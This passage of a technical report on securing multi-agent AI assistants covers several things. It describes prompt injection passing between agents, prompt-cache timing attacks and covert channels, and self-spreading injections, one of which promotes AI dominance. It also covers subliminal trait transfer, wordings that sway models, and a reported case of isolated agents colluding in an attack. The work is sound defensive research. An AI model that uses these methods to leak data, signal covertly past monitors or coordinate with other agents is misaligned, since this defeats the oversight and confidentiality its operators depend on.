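where a bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. Combining two labels gives the higher of the two types, so a context that contains twenty yes-or-no answers still has the type bool, although twenty such answers can distinguish about a million cases. An attacker can't easily exploit this because the planning model chooses the questions, but a cautious policy would also limit their number.

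With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against Fides with its policies turned off, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With policies on, no attack succeeded against either, so Fides's advantage is that it can complete more tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
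|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policies on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with the same policies, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and newer ones would probably lose less. But some of the banking failures are intentional, and no model can avoid them. Many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. Costa and colleagues didn't include the restricted answers in these tests because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so the results don't show how much restricted answers help.

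### Policies, labels and tired users

All of this depends on someone writing good policies and labels. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and admits he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's readers were its sender and recipients, although someone may have forwarded it to others. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That rule gives a clear baseline for a benchmark, but a firm has no list of future attacks and could easily miss a field.

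A policy can ask the user to approve doubtful calls, but users who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The office assistant could reasonably ask for approval the first time it pays a supplier. If it asked about every amount, the user would soon approve the requests without reading them, including the one for €4,900.

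These designs also leave the planning model exposed to tool descriptions, which it needs to write a plan. Costa and colleagues assume the descriptions are trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes trust in the tools themselves as a shared assumption of CaMeL, Fides and similar systems. A shadowing attack like the one on WhatsApp could still work. The malicious description would lead the planning model to write the attacker's phone number into the program, and the interpreter would presumably trust the number because it came from the planning model. These designs therefore still need pinned descriptions and tightly limited capabilities.

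### Information that escapes the labels

A program can reveal a value without copying it. In this example, the courier is paid only if the email is marked urgent:

```python
payee = "paper supplier"
if email_is_urgent:
    payee = "courier"
```

If the email isn't urgent, the program skips the third line, and `payee` can keep its trusted label even though its value now depends on the email. Anyone who sees the payment learns that the email wasn't urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby, Gordon and Sands found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter misses such dependencies. The three also found that CaMeL can leak private data when it retries failed programs, because each failure that depends on the data can reveal a little more.

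Fides tracks copied data but not what an observer can infer from the choice or order of tool calls. Its security model also leaves out timing. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because, if every such inference had to be prevented, an agent that had read something confidential could make almost no further calls with publicly visible effects.

Within a single request, CaMeL's planning model never reads the labeled values, so Odersky and colleagues' objection that values lose their labels in a model's context doesn't apply. It could apply to the next request if the planning model's context included the previous answer. Fides handles this case better because every message in its history has a label. However, CaMeL loses its labels when one agent writes instructions for another.

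### An instruction made from untrusted text

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants' details. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator never showed the planted text to their planning models, and their programs stayed the same. But the orchestrator's program then built a message for the notification agent from "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" followed by the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

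In boundary laundering, untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. It accounted for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the test on a modified version of AgentDojo, about nine out of 4,745.

They also prove that the problem is general, as long as users may ask for any combination of tools. If an agent with an untrusted tool has a sub-agent, some request will make the agent pass the tool's output to the sub-agent as an instruction. If it has no sub-agent, it has a parent, and some request will make the parent send the agent's answer back to the agent as a new instruction. The proof shows that every such system has at least one dangerous request, but it doesn't show how common these requests are.

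Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. In the office assistant, the orchestrator would call the payments sub-agent like this:

```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the invoice in the variable.",
    variables={"invoice": invoice},
)
```

The payments sub-agent's planning model reads only the instruction, not the invoice, though its program can use the invoice. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their labels, so a policy at the bank tool can still reject a fraudster's account number.

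No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL on any of the five models. Its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's, a difference that could be due to chance. But the implementation misses the same dependencies as CaMeL, and it covers only systems in which each sub-agent has one parent and communicates only through calls and replies. It therefore doesn't cover the simple version of the office assistant, which uses a shared message list.

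### What a sub-agent may return

Many agents start sub-agents with fresh contexts but don't use CaMeL or Fides. A fresh context keeps the emails away from the orchestrator until the mail reader answers. After that, the protection depends on what the answer can contain. Suppose the firm has 200 registered suppliers and never pays more than €5,000 in a single payment.

| What the mail reader returns | Information it can carry | Can it contain an instruction? | Harm a misled mail reader can still cause |
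|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an invoice is due | 1 bit | No | A false or missed payment |
| A supplier from the register | 7.6 bits | No | Payment to the wrong supplier |
| An amount in cents up to €5,000 | 18.9 bits | No | An overpayment |
| A written summary | No fixed limit | Yes | Anything the orchestrator may do |

(A choice among *n* values carries log₂ *n* bits, and there are 500,000 possible amounts.)

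The harness has to enforce these limits in ordinary code, since asking the mail reader to answer briefly doesn't enforce anything. A single free-text field removes the protection. If the invoice record contains an amount, a date and a remarks field, an attacker can put the instruction in the remarks. The builder can remove the field or keep it in a variable that the orchestrator's model can't read.

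Hiding an answer also prevents the orchestrator from noticing honest mistakes. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The parent's planning model had written its program before the answer arrived, so the program continued with the wrong data. The mail reader could similarly return last week's invoice when the orchestrator asked for this week's. If the mail reader also returns the due date as a separate field, the orchestrator's program can check the date before ordering the payment.

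## Prompt caches shared between requests

A fixed format limits what the mail reader can send to the orchestrator, but it does not stop the server that runs the models from caching some of its work on one request and reusing it for others. If another component uses the same server, it may be able to find out what the mail reader has read without receiving a message from it.

### Why servers keep a prompt's opening

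Before a model writes anything, it processes its whole context. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it reuses for every later token. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests that begin with the same text therefore produce the same keys and values up to the first difference, and the server can compute them once for both. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who each ask the model to imagine it is an IT expert and explain how to install an operating system. One wants Windows and the other Linux, so the server only needs to compute new keys and values for the last word. If the first words differ, the server can't reuse anything.

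Agents benefit a lot from prompt caching because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt's opening and 0.1 times to reuse it. Over ten requests, a shared opening then costs 2.15 times its normal price instead of ten times. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can also cut the wait for the first token by up to 80%.

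### What a fast reply gives away

Suppose a server processes ten tokens per millisecond, and everything else in a request takes 200 milliseconds. A request of 5,000 tokens then takes 700 milliseconds. If the server already holds the first 4,800 tokens, the request takes only 220 milliseconds.

Suppose a competitor has a copy of a draft contract and wants to know whether the firm has received it. The competitor sends the office assistant's standard instructions followed by the contract, and times the reply. A reply after 220 milliseconds means somebody recently sent the same text, while one after 700 means nobody did or the server has since deleted the cached copy. Random variations of 50 milliseconds wouldn't hide this difference, but they would hide the 10 milliseconds that a match of 100 tokens saves.

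The competitor has to reproduce the exact text before the contract. It also gets only one clean attempt, because its own request puts the contract in the cache.

### The audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services had this problem. To look for caches shared between customers, they collected two sets of 250 response times. For one set, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then an account at a different organization sent a prompt with the same first 95%. For the other set, they timed random prompts that nobody had sent before.

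Without a shared cache, both sets come from the same distribution. Let *F*₁(*t*) be the share of replies in the first set that arrive within time *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) the share in the second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between them,

*D* = maxₜ [*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₂(*t*)].

If 90% of the first set arrive within 300 milliseconds but only 15% of the second do, *D* is at least 0.75. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests.

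In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache between customers, including OpenAI for one of its embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared caches only within an organization, as both companies had documented. Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the problem in its embedding model.

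The other nine providers may also have had caches that the timing test did not detect. DeepSeek's replies reported cache hits, but the test found no difference in timing. An attacker with the same equipment would have had trouble exploiting such a cache.

### Recovering an unknown prompt

Confirming a guessed prompt is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues considered guessing a prompt one token at a time, but they couldn't reliably detect when one more token matched, and one wrong token ruins all later guesses.

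Wu and colleagues succeeded under more favorable conditions. Their attack, PromptPeek, relies on the order in which a server handles requests. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models, serves the waiting request with the longest cached match first. An attacker can therefore submit several possible continuations and use the order of the replies to tell which one matches the cached prompt. The attacker then repeats this for the next token.

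The attacker is an ordinary user with no control over the server, but knows how the server orders requests and deletes old entries, and how the model splits text into tokens. In tests with Llama2-13B on one graphics processor, the attack had these average success rates:

- 99% at recovering all or part of a user's input when the attacker knew the template around it
- 98% at recovering the template when the attacker knew the input
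- 95% without knowledge of either

With a known template, 60 requests were enough to recover a person's gender, age, weight and height. These results come from simulated traffic on the researchers' own server. They show that extraction is possible with this scheduling rule, but not that it would work against a large commercial service.

### Faster replies for everyone in the queue

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that a provider can't hide cache hits just by delaying those replies until they look like uncached ones. When the server skips work on one request, it starts the next one sooner, so every request waiting behind it finishes earlier. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore test a guess by sending it with some unrelated requests behind it and timing only those.

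Sun and Xiao measure success as the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. With recorded traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. With four servers, the score for 1,024-token texts fell to between 0.60 and 0.71.

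Even an accurate attack can produce mostly false positives when few of the guessed texts are in the cache. If only one candidate text in 1,000 is cached, Sun and Xiao's bounds guarantee only a 14% chance that a positive result is correct. A positive result is much more likely to be correct when the attacker tests one well-founded suspicion than when they try thousands of texts.

### Which requests share a cache today

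The main providers now document separation between customers.

| Service | Requests can share a cache within |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One organization and processing region |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Claude on Microsoft Foundry | One workspace, a subdivision of an organization |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organization |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | One organization, according to Anthropic; one project, according to Google Cloud |

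The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, and the last one also draws on Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*. While the disagreement about Google's service remains unresolved, a cautious firm should assume the wider boundary.

None of these boundaries automatically separates two sub-agents of the same customer. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, two requests inside the boundary share a cache if their model, speed setting and opening match. An ordinary sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, so its first request doesn't match its parent's. But a fork inherits the parent's whole conversation, so it reads the parent's cache immediately. When Claude Code starts several sub-agents with the same opening, it holds back all but the first for up to five seconds so that the others can reuse the first one's cache.

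Different instructions prevent accidental cache matches but not deliberate ones. Suppose the calendar plug-in can send its own requests to the model provider through the firm's account. It could copy the mail reader's instructions, add a document and learn whether the mail reader has read it. OpenAI and Anthropic both report in each reply how many input tokens came from the cache, so the plug-in wouldn't need to time the replies.

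OpenAI's recent models cache a prompt's opening only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, and match it only at certain points, such as the end of a message. The plug-in would therefore probably have to guess a whole email. It could realistically do this for a document it already has or a form letter with one unknown detail. A model inside a sub-agent is less dangerous than a plug-in with direct access, because the harness writes the start of the model's context and can withhold the token counts.

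### Information without a message

This attack can work even when both components hold correct tokens. The mail reader has permission to read the mailbox, and the plug-in has permission to use the model. Neither sends the other anything, but the plug-in learns about the mail reader's input. This is Lampson's confinement problem. The leak is through a cache on the provider's server, which the firm doesn't control and which doesn't appear in the assistant's reference graph.

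The mail reader doesn't have to cooperate, but if an attacker controls its code, the mail reader can also use the cache to send data to the plug-in. The two could agree on a long text for each bit. The mail reader then sends the model only the texts for bits that are one, and the plug-in checks which texts are in the cache. Each text works only once until its entry expires, because checking a text also stores it.

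Like most covert channels, this one threatens secrecy rather than the payment itself, because caching does not affect the model's output, according to Anthropic.

### Separate caches and secret salts

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which completely prevents leaks between users. The firm could get the same protection between components on Anthropic's own API by giving each component its own workspace.

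Estimates differ on how much efficiency is lost when users stop sharing a cache. Gu and colleagues expect users to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different people rarely send prompts with the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gains, and proposes partial sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) also proposes partial sharing, and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of designs that isolate users. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a shared cache as matching a request with any entry that has the same opening, whichever customer sent it. The loss from separating caches therefore depends mainly on how many of those matches were between requests that can no longer share a cache.

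In the office assistant, the sub-agents have different instructions, so separation would cost little. It costs more if ten sub-agents share an opening. Suppose each makes 20 calls while the cache entry lasts. At OpenAI's prices, in multiples of the cost of processing the opening once, a shared cache costs

1.25 + 199 × 0.1 = 21.15,

while separate caches cost

10 × 1.25 + 190 × 0.1 = 31.5,

or about half as much again. If each sub-agent makes only one call, separation raises the cost from 2.15 to 10, even with caching turned off to avoid the storage charge.

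A salt separates requests without dividing the server's memory. The server program vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and finds each block by a hash. If *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on are the blocks of text, the salted hashes are

*h*₀ = H(salt, *b*₀) and *h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *b*ⱼ).

Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing the salt changes every hash. With different salts, the mail reader and the plug-in would never match each other's cache entries, but two sub-agents with the same salt could still share entries. Using salts loses as much reuse as keeping separate caches with the same boundaries.

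The salt has to be secret or chosen by the harness, because otherwise the plug-in could put the mail reader's salt in its own request. In effect, the salt is a bearer token for part of the cache. OpenAI offers a similar setting, `prompt_cache_key`, and says that separate keys "help prevent" probing between users. The keys in its examples contain customer numbers, so a component that could set its own key could easily guess another one. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, suggests that every request carry an access token naming the customer and that the cache check it too. A server could then derive the salt from the token, so no component could choose another's.

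### Delays and selective sharing

A provider can keep the cache shared and try to hide it by delaying replies. *Mirage* (2026) holds back a reply that used the cache so that it looks like one that didn't. In the worst case, users wait as long as they would with separate caches, but the provider still saves the computation. However, if Mirage delays only the reply that used the cache, requests behind it still finish early, and Sun and Xiao's attack should work.

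Sun and Xiao calculate that random delays would have to average 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply to reduce the attacker's score to 0.1 on an idle server. These delays are about 9 to 16 times as long as the timing difference they hide.

A provider can instead work out when each reply would have been ready without the shared cache, and release it then. *Isonomy* (2026) calculates these times by replaying the server's scheduling decisions. It claims nearly the throughput of full sharing, but its users don't get faster replies from other groups' text. Sun and Xiao prove that no design can avoid this tradeoff, because any benefit a customer can observe also leaks information. If a design leaks nothing, only the provider can benefit from sharing between customers. Delaying replies doesn't prevent leaks if the reply or the bill still reports the cached tokens.

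*CacheSolidarity* (2026) shares most cached text between requests and isolates only prompt openings that look like part of an attack. It doesn't protect an opening if the attacker is the first to reuse it, so a correct first guess succeeds. Sun and Xiao also found that the marks it puts on suspicious entries themselves leak information, with a score of 0.97 to 0.98.

They recommend a separate salt for each group of components that are allowed to see each other's input, set by the layer that can identify the groups. In the office assistant, that layer is the harness, which can give the mail reader and the calendar plug-in different salts and let sub-agents that read the same documents share one. But the harness has to be the only route to the model provider, because a plug-in with the firm's API key could otherwise send requests with any salt it had obtained.

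## Agents that run on the same weights

With separate salts, the mail reader and the payments sub-agent no longer match each other's cache entries. They may still be two instances of one model, running on the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Capabilities limit what each instance can reach but don't change how it computes, so both would still process the same text in the same way.

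Running agents on the same weights could weaken isolation even if every token and channel works. An email that fools one instance may fool the other too. The instances may choose the same action without exchanging messages. One may also respond to patterns in the other's output that a different model would miss. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and much of it concerns models that are similar but not identical.

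### A checker with the same weaknesses

Suppose the firm adds a checker, a second model instance that rereads each email and compares it with the payment order. The bank tool pays only if it receives one capability from the payments sub-agent and another from the checker. This copies the rule that two employees must sign a large cheque, and it assumes the two agents don't make the same mistakes.

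Let *p* be the probability that an injected email fools one instance, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two instances' failures. The probability that the email fools both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each instance fails 10% of the time, the results are:

| Correlation | Email fools both | Checker misses an email that fooled the mail reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
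| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, the second signature adds nothing.

Identical weights don't guarantee that correlation, because a model's output is partly random. If every malicious email had the same 10% chance of fooling an instance, two instances would fail independently. If one email in ten always worked and the others never did, the instances would always fail together. If one email in five worked half the time and the others never did, each instance would still fail 10% of the time, but both would fail on the same email 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5²), a correlation of about 0.44. The checker's different instructions may lower the correlation further.

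An attacker can raise it again by testing emails on their own copy of the model, or through the provider's public service, and sending only one that works nearly every time. A second instance of the same model probably offers little protection against that email.

*PlanFlip* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a group of agents running on identical models. A single injection during planning affected all later sub-tasks and biased a critic that ran on the same model.

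### Correlated errors between different models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

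On Helm, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. A Llama text model and a later Llama model that also handles images, and apparently builds on the text model, agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

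These percentages can't replace *ρ* in the formula because they describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail, not how often both fail. Exam questions also differ from emails written to deceive a model. In a second experiment, closer to the checker's task, Kim and colleagues had one model judge the others' answers against its own. Each judge gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company.

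### The same choice without a message

Two instances of one model that receive the same context assign the same probability to every possible output. If the model picks one of ten options 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, two instances will make the same choice about 64% of the time, compared with 10% for two people choosing at random. The instances don't need a communication channel to make matching choices, so removing channels doesn't prevent them from doing so.

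Correlated failures make limits on individual sub-agents less reassuring. Suppose ten purchasing sub-agents can each spend €500, and each has a 10% chance of being misled by the same price list. The expected loss is €500 whether or not their failures are correlated, but the chance of losing the full €5,000 rises from one in ten billion if they fail independently to one in ten if they always fail together. A shared budget below €5,000 would reduce the maximum loss.

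Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market offers some indirect evidence about different models. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that agreement may be legitimate, since all the firms used the same job description and some applicants may not have suited it, but the models didn't need to communicate to reject the same people.

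Real agents may also find a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation that launched the agents used several models, so the incident doesn't show that shared weights caused the cooperation.

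### Injections that spread from agent to agent

A shared weakness matters more if the first agent an attacker fools passes the attack on to others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) credits Lee and Tiwari with the first demonstration, in 2024, of a malicious prompt that copies itself between connected agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) lists later versions that travelled through stored emails, group messages and configuration files.

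*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared how readily such texts spread among different models. In the first set-up, six agents worked on a software project. One had instructions to hold and spread a certain belief, and at first it could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

A belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily.

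In the second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an infection could survive only in their files. Here the text was a request that each agent carry out an action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source, and pass the request on. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed most of these texts against Claude Haiku 4.5, and they usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, though both had resisted the belief in AI dominance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant.

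These experiments compare groups that run on different models. They show that a text developed against one model can work on another company's model, so identical weights aren't necessary. They don't show how an infection moves through a mixed group, although Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that a belief would be less likely to survive intact there.

The infection rate depended heavily on where an agent stored the text. Each agent could edit a file in its workspace that became part of its standing instructions at the next start. Agents that had saved the text there infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that had saved it in another file infected 17%, mostly because they ignored or overlooked it after restarting. An infection grows if each infected agent passes it to more than one other on average. With three meetings each, agents in the first group would cause an average of 1.65 new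 infections (3 × 0.55) and those in the second 0.51, so the second outbreak would die out.

This suggests that an agent should not have the capability to write its own standing instructions. The comparison doesn't directly test this measure, because the agents chose where to save the text, and those that avoided the instruction file may have been more doubtful from the start.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new texts to overcome it. They also failed to develop a text that spread through posts on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

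Like protocol pivoting, these attacks may benefit from agents' trust in each other. *When Child Inherits* (2026), which studies how one injection spreads through sub-agents, cites earlier work in which models that resisted a direct injection were vulnerable to the same request from another agent.

### What subliminal learning showed

The idea that one instance might read more in another's output than an outsider could comes mainly from research on training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it on open models:

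1. A teacher model receives instructions to love cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model, which never sees the teacher's instructions, trains on what remains.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student was trained on a million such lists and then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student and its teacher were based on the same Qwen model.

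Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on teacher and student starting from the same model. Their theoretical argument is easiest to follow in a simplified case. Let *θ* be the weights that both models start from, and let *θ* + Δ be the teacher's weights after it acquires a small trait. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's output on some input changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

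*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ.

To see whether this step leads towards the teacher, take its dot product with Δ:

Δᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A list of numbers can work as well as a text about cats. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments don't match this setup exactly, because the teacher often has a prompt rather than new weights and the student sees only a filtered sample of its output.

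### Training on another model's output

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a trait can pass between different models. The table shows, in percent, each student's result after training alongside either its result before training or a control student's result.

| Source | Teacher and student | Trait | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen to Llama | Naming cats | 0 | A few |
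| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) | Qwen to OLMo | Naming cats | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | OLMo to Qwen | Naming cats | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| *Beyond Owls* (2026) | Qwen to Nemotron | Counting letters correctly | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The Llama result comes from the same million lists that strongly affected the Qwen student. Direct training on letter counting raised the Nemotron model's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could do the task.

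*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless reports that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Transfer could also work in one direction between two models but fail in the other. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites further work in which traits passed between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers. The effect therefore seems to be much stronger when models share a starting model, but doesn't seem to strictly require it.

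The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training under its default standing instructions on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when tested under the same instructions. Without those instructions, the rate at the same LoRA setting was 12.9%. Standing instructions that called the model ChatGPT raised the maximum to 97.9%, again only when the instructions in training and testing matched. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that LoRA wasn't required, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is probably overstated. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier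 studies also found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

All these results concern training. The payments sub-agent's weights don't change when it reads a payment order, so it can't acquire a hidden preference this way. The firm would face the problem if it later trained one sub-agent on another's saved messages. The capabilities that governed those messages would then no longer matter, because the trait would be part of the new model.

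### Hidden influence between running agents

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar happens when agents only exchange messages. Each chain had six agents running on the same model. The researchers gave the first agent an apparently meaningless preference that they had found to bias the model towards a certain animal. The agents then talked to each other, and the researchers discarded conversations that mentioned the animal.

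The bias reached the other agents but weakened along the chain. In the first three agents, it was almost always stronger than the effect of a conversation about random numbers. By the sixth agent, it was stronger for only three of the ten animals tested.

Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether hidden preferences affected truthfulness in a chain of three agents. Accuracy differed by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points between the preference that led to the most correct answers and the one that led to the fewest. Having the conversation at all lowered accuracy more. The model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly without a conversation, while the third agent answered 73.3% to 74.6% correctly after one, depending on the preference.

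The experiment tested only chains in which every agent had the same weights, so it doesn't show that identical weights are necessary. Weckbecker and colleagues expect the link between a meaningless preference and a particular animal to differ between models. If they are right, putting a different model in the middle of the chain might weaken the effect.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, found a stronger run-time effect that doesn't depend on who wrote the text. They put an irrelevant story before a yes-or-no question and varied the wording of its sentences without changing their meaning. Each choice of wording slightly changed the odds of a "yes", and the changes roughly added up:

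log(odds of "yes") ≈ *β*₀ + *β*₁ + *β*₂ + … + *β*ₙ.

Here *β*₀ is a fixed starting value and each other *β* is the effect of one sentence's wording. Rewording six sentences raised the probability that Qwen3-8B answered "yes" to a moral question from 6% to 99.93%. On the logarithmic scale, that is an increase of about 10, or 1.7 per sentence. A single increase of 1.7 would have raised the probability only to about 25%.

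The effect often carries over to other models. Among 16 models without a reasoning step, wordings and lists chosen for one model pushed most of the others in the same direction, especially within the same family. This transfer was clearly better than chance for irrelevant lists of animals and for some other kinds of text. It is a fairly weak standard, though, because a model may shift in that direction without giving a different answer. Some frontier models that reason before answering were also vulnerable when the researchers chose the text specifically for them.

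The receiver's weights therefore matter more than the sender's. An outsider who can query the payments sub-agent's model thousands of times can look for wordings that sway it, whatever model the outsider uses to write them. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also warn that models could hide information from each other in ordinary text. There is still little evidence that identical weights create a special risk of unintended influence between running agents.

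### Using different models

The checker calculation gives the clearest reason to mix models, because a second opinion is more useful when the correlation is lower. In 15 of 16 comparisons in *PlanFlip*, the proposed defenses did better than baselines that used the same model throughout, and the paper calls a mixture of models a "security prerequisite".

The checker doesn't have to be as good as the first model. If the mail reader fails 10% of the time and an independent checker fails 55% of the time, together they let 5.5% of attacks through. A checker that fails only 10% of the time does no better if its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the mail reader's. However, a weak checker may refuse more legitimate payments, which the firm also has to consider.

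Mixing models can also stop an infection from spreading. Suppose each infected agent meets three others and infects 55% of those that run on a susceptible model. If half of the agents run on an immune model, each infected agent infects about 0.83 others on average instead of 1.65, and the outbreak dies out. This works only if the second model is immune to the infecting text. As the second model, GPT-5.4 would have helped against one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' attacks but done little against the others.

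Models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of Hugging Face's leaderboard, the rate at which two models gave the same answer when both were wrong was 6.6 percentage points higher if they shared a company and 7.6 points higher if they shared an architecture. But models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate for random choices. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

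An attacker who knows both models can write an email that fools both. The firm could measure the correlation by running a set of attacks through both models and counting how often both fail on the same attack, but the result would hold only for attacks of that kind. A second provider would also see the firm's emails, unless the firm ran the second model on its own computers.

### Narrow messages and checks that aren't models

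If the mail reader can return only typed fields, it can't pass on a self-spreading instruction or a carefully worded story. This protection doesn't depend on which models the firm uses. The restriction also limits the assistant to answers that fit the format, and some hidden influence may still get through.

One of Boix-Adsera and Tessler's tests replaced the story with a record of technical details, such as a time, a region and a priority level. The record had 12 fields with six possible values each, or about 31 bits. Changing only those values moved Qwen3-14B from almost always preferring the number 7 to almost always preferring 5. The office assistant's supplier and amount fields carry about 27 bits, so a misled mail reader can send nearly as much information through them. A payment decision is probably harder to sway than a preference between two numbers, but a typed field isn't safe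 merely because it contains no sentence.

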